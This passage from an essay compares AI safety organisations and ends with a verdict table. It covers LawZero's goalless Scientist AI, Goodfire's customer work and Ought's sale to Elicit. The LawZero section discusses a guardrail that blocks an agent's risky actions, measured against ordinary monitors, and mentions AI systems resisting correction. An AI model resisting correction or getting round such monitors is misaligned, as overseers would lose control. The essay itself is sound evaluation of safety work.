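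All of them should be impressed if Goodfire published a serious fault in a customer's model that the customer would rather have kept quiet. Outsiders can't see the private findings or what OpenAI does with them, and those may be the most important part of the work.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop Scientist AI, his design for a system without goals of its own. Scientist AI could first serve as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's riskier actions.

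Of these cases, LawZero's work is the least likely to be done for profit. Customers want AI that books flights or fixes code, so a system designed not to act is hard to sell. But the work is also less likely to have an effect, because companies that build agents would have to install the guardrail, and they may refuse if it is slow or often blocks harmless actions. A company could also use what LawZero learns about accurate prediction to build a better agent.

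LawZero's idea comes closest to passing the strict test, because a system that really had no goals would have no reason to resist correction, even if it were very capable. But to succeed, the project would also have to stop users from turning the system into an agent.

Supporters of frontier companies would doubt that a non-profit can afford models powerful enough to supervise the best agents. They would be more interested if a developer agreed to try the guardrail. Someone who wants measured gains could compare the guardrail with an ordinary monitoring model on the same agents. If both blocked one in a hundred harmless actions and LawZero's caught more of the harmful ones, that would be some evidence for LawZero's approach, unless its model was simply more capable.

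Critics of corporate power disagree with each other here. Some would like a project that doesn't need to sell anything. Gebru and Torres prefer systems built for defined tasks, so they would probably object to another general-purpose system even if it never acted by itself.

That comparison also suggests a stopping rule. If the guardrail did no better than a monitor that is cheap to run over several generations of models, or if systems trained this way began to pursue goals, LawZero would have good reason to try something else. Its donors could ask it to commit to such a rule now. No one, including LawZero's staff, can yet know whether a system without goals will stay that way as it becomes more capable.

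### Ought and Elicit

Ought began as an alignment research charity whose mission was to "scale up good reasoning". It changed direction several times and once ran a prediction market. Eventually it built Elicit, a tool for researchers. In September 2023 it sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of its staff moved there. In early 2025 the company raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million.

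The MATS contractor compared this to OpenAI's conversion from a charity, which some critics call a theft, and wondered how Ought's donors felt about investors owning what the donations had paid for. Austin Chen, a friend of Elicit's founders, replied that the donors were probably pleased. Using Ought's tax filings and Claude, he estimated that the charity had spent about $10 million over its life and had got back $8 million by selling its shares in Elicit. Ought now has an independent board and can spend the money on its original mission. It recently gave Lightcone roughly $1 million for work on using AI to improve reasoning. The contractor added a note to the original post directing readers to Chen's reply.

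Chen's figures resolve much of the complaint, but they don't show whether Ought got a fair price. At a valuation of $100 million, $8 million would buy 8% of Elicit. Ought did well if it owned about that much, but if it owned 30% and sold early, its donors paid for a large gain that went to somebody else. An outsider would need to know the size of the stake and the date of the sale to judge the price.

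The answer to "would somebody do this for profit?" has also changed. When Ought started, it was probably no. Today investors fund Elicit, and general-purpose chatbots compete with it, so a safety donor has little reason to fund it. Donors may also be losing interest in the whole area. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI that helps with forecasting and sound reasoning carried a notice that the fund behind it was winding down.

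Elicit would not rate highly as AI safety work on any of the four views. It fails the strict test because a better research assistant doesn't make a superhuman system safe. People who learn by experiment would like that it has real users, but most of those users aren't looking for faults in frontier models. To count as differential progress, it would have to improve people's judgement more than next year's ordinary chatbot will, and it may speed up AI researchers as much as anyone else. Critics of funding would examine the sale most closely.

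But Ought does well on the question of what a project has abandoned, because it dropped ideas that weren't working and changed its purpose publicly. Many safety charities have never done either. Outsiders can't know what the same researchers would have found if they had stayed with alignment.

### The verdicts

| | Safe Superintelligence | Goodfire | LawZero | Ought and Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
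| Only the hardest part counts | Right target, no plan to test | Helpful, but not a solution | Closest to passing | Fails |
| Useful work needs frontier models | Has the computing power, shares no methods | Best fit of the four | Needs a developer to adopt it | Real users, but not for safety |
| Gains must beat capability | Nothing to measure | Must find what simpler tests miss | Must beat an ordinary monitor | Must beat ordinary chatbots |
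| Funding and power decide | Answers mainly to investors | Depends on who can block publication | Nothing to sell, but critics split on its aim | Depends on the price of the shares |
| Useful? | Unknown | Probably | Perhaps very, if it works | Somewhat, but little for the central problem |
| Genuine? | Unknown | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Co-opted? | Unknown | Main risk is pressure from customers | No clear sign | Not clearly, since it changed openly |
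| What would change the verdict | A safety plan or an outside evaluation | An embarrassing finding about a customer, or a list of purely commercial ones | A fair trial of the guardrail | The size of Ought's stake and the date it sold |

A job candidate can often fill in more of this table than a donor can. Someone with an offer from Safe Superintelligence could ask to read its safety plan under a confidentiality agreement, and someone joining Goodfire could ask what share of its engineers' time goes to problems no customer has raised. A refusal wouldn't prove anything, but it would be a reason to hesitate before committing several years to the job.
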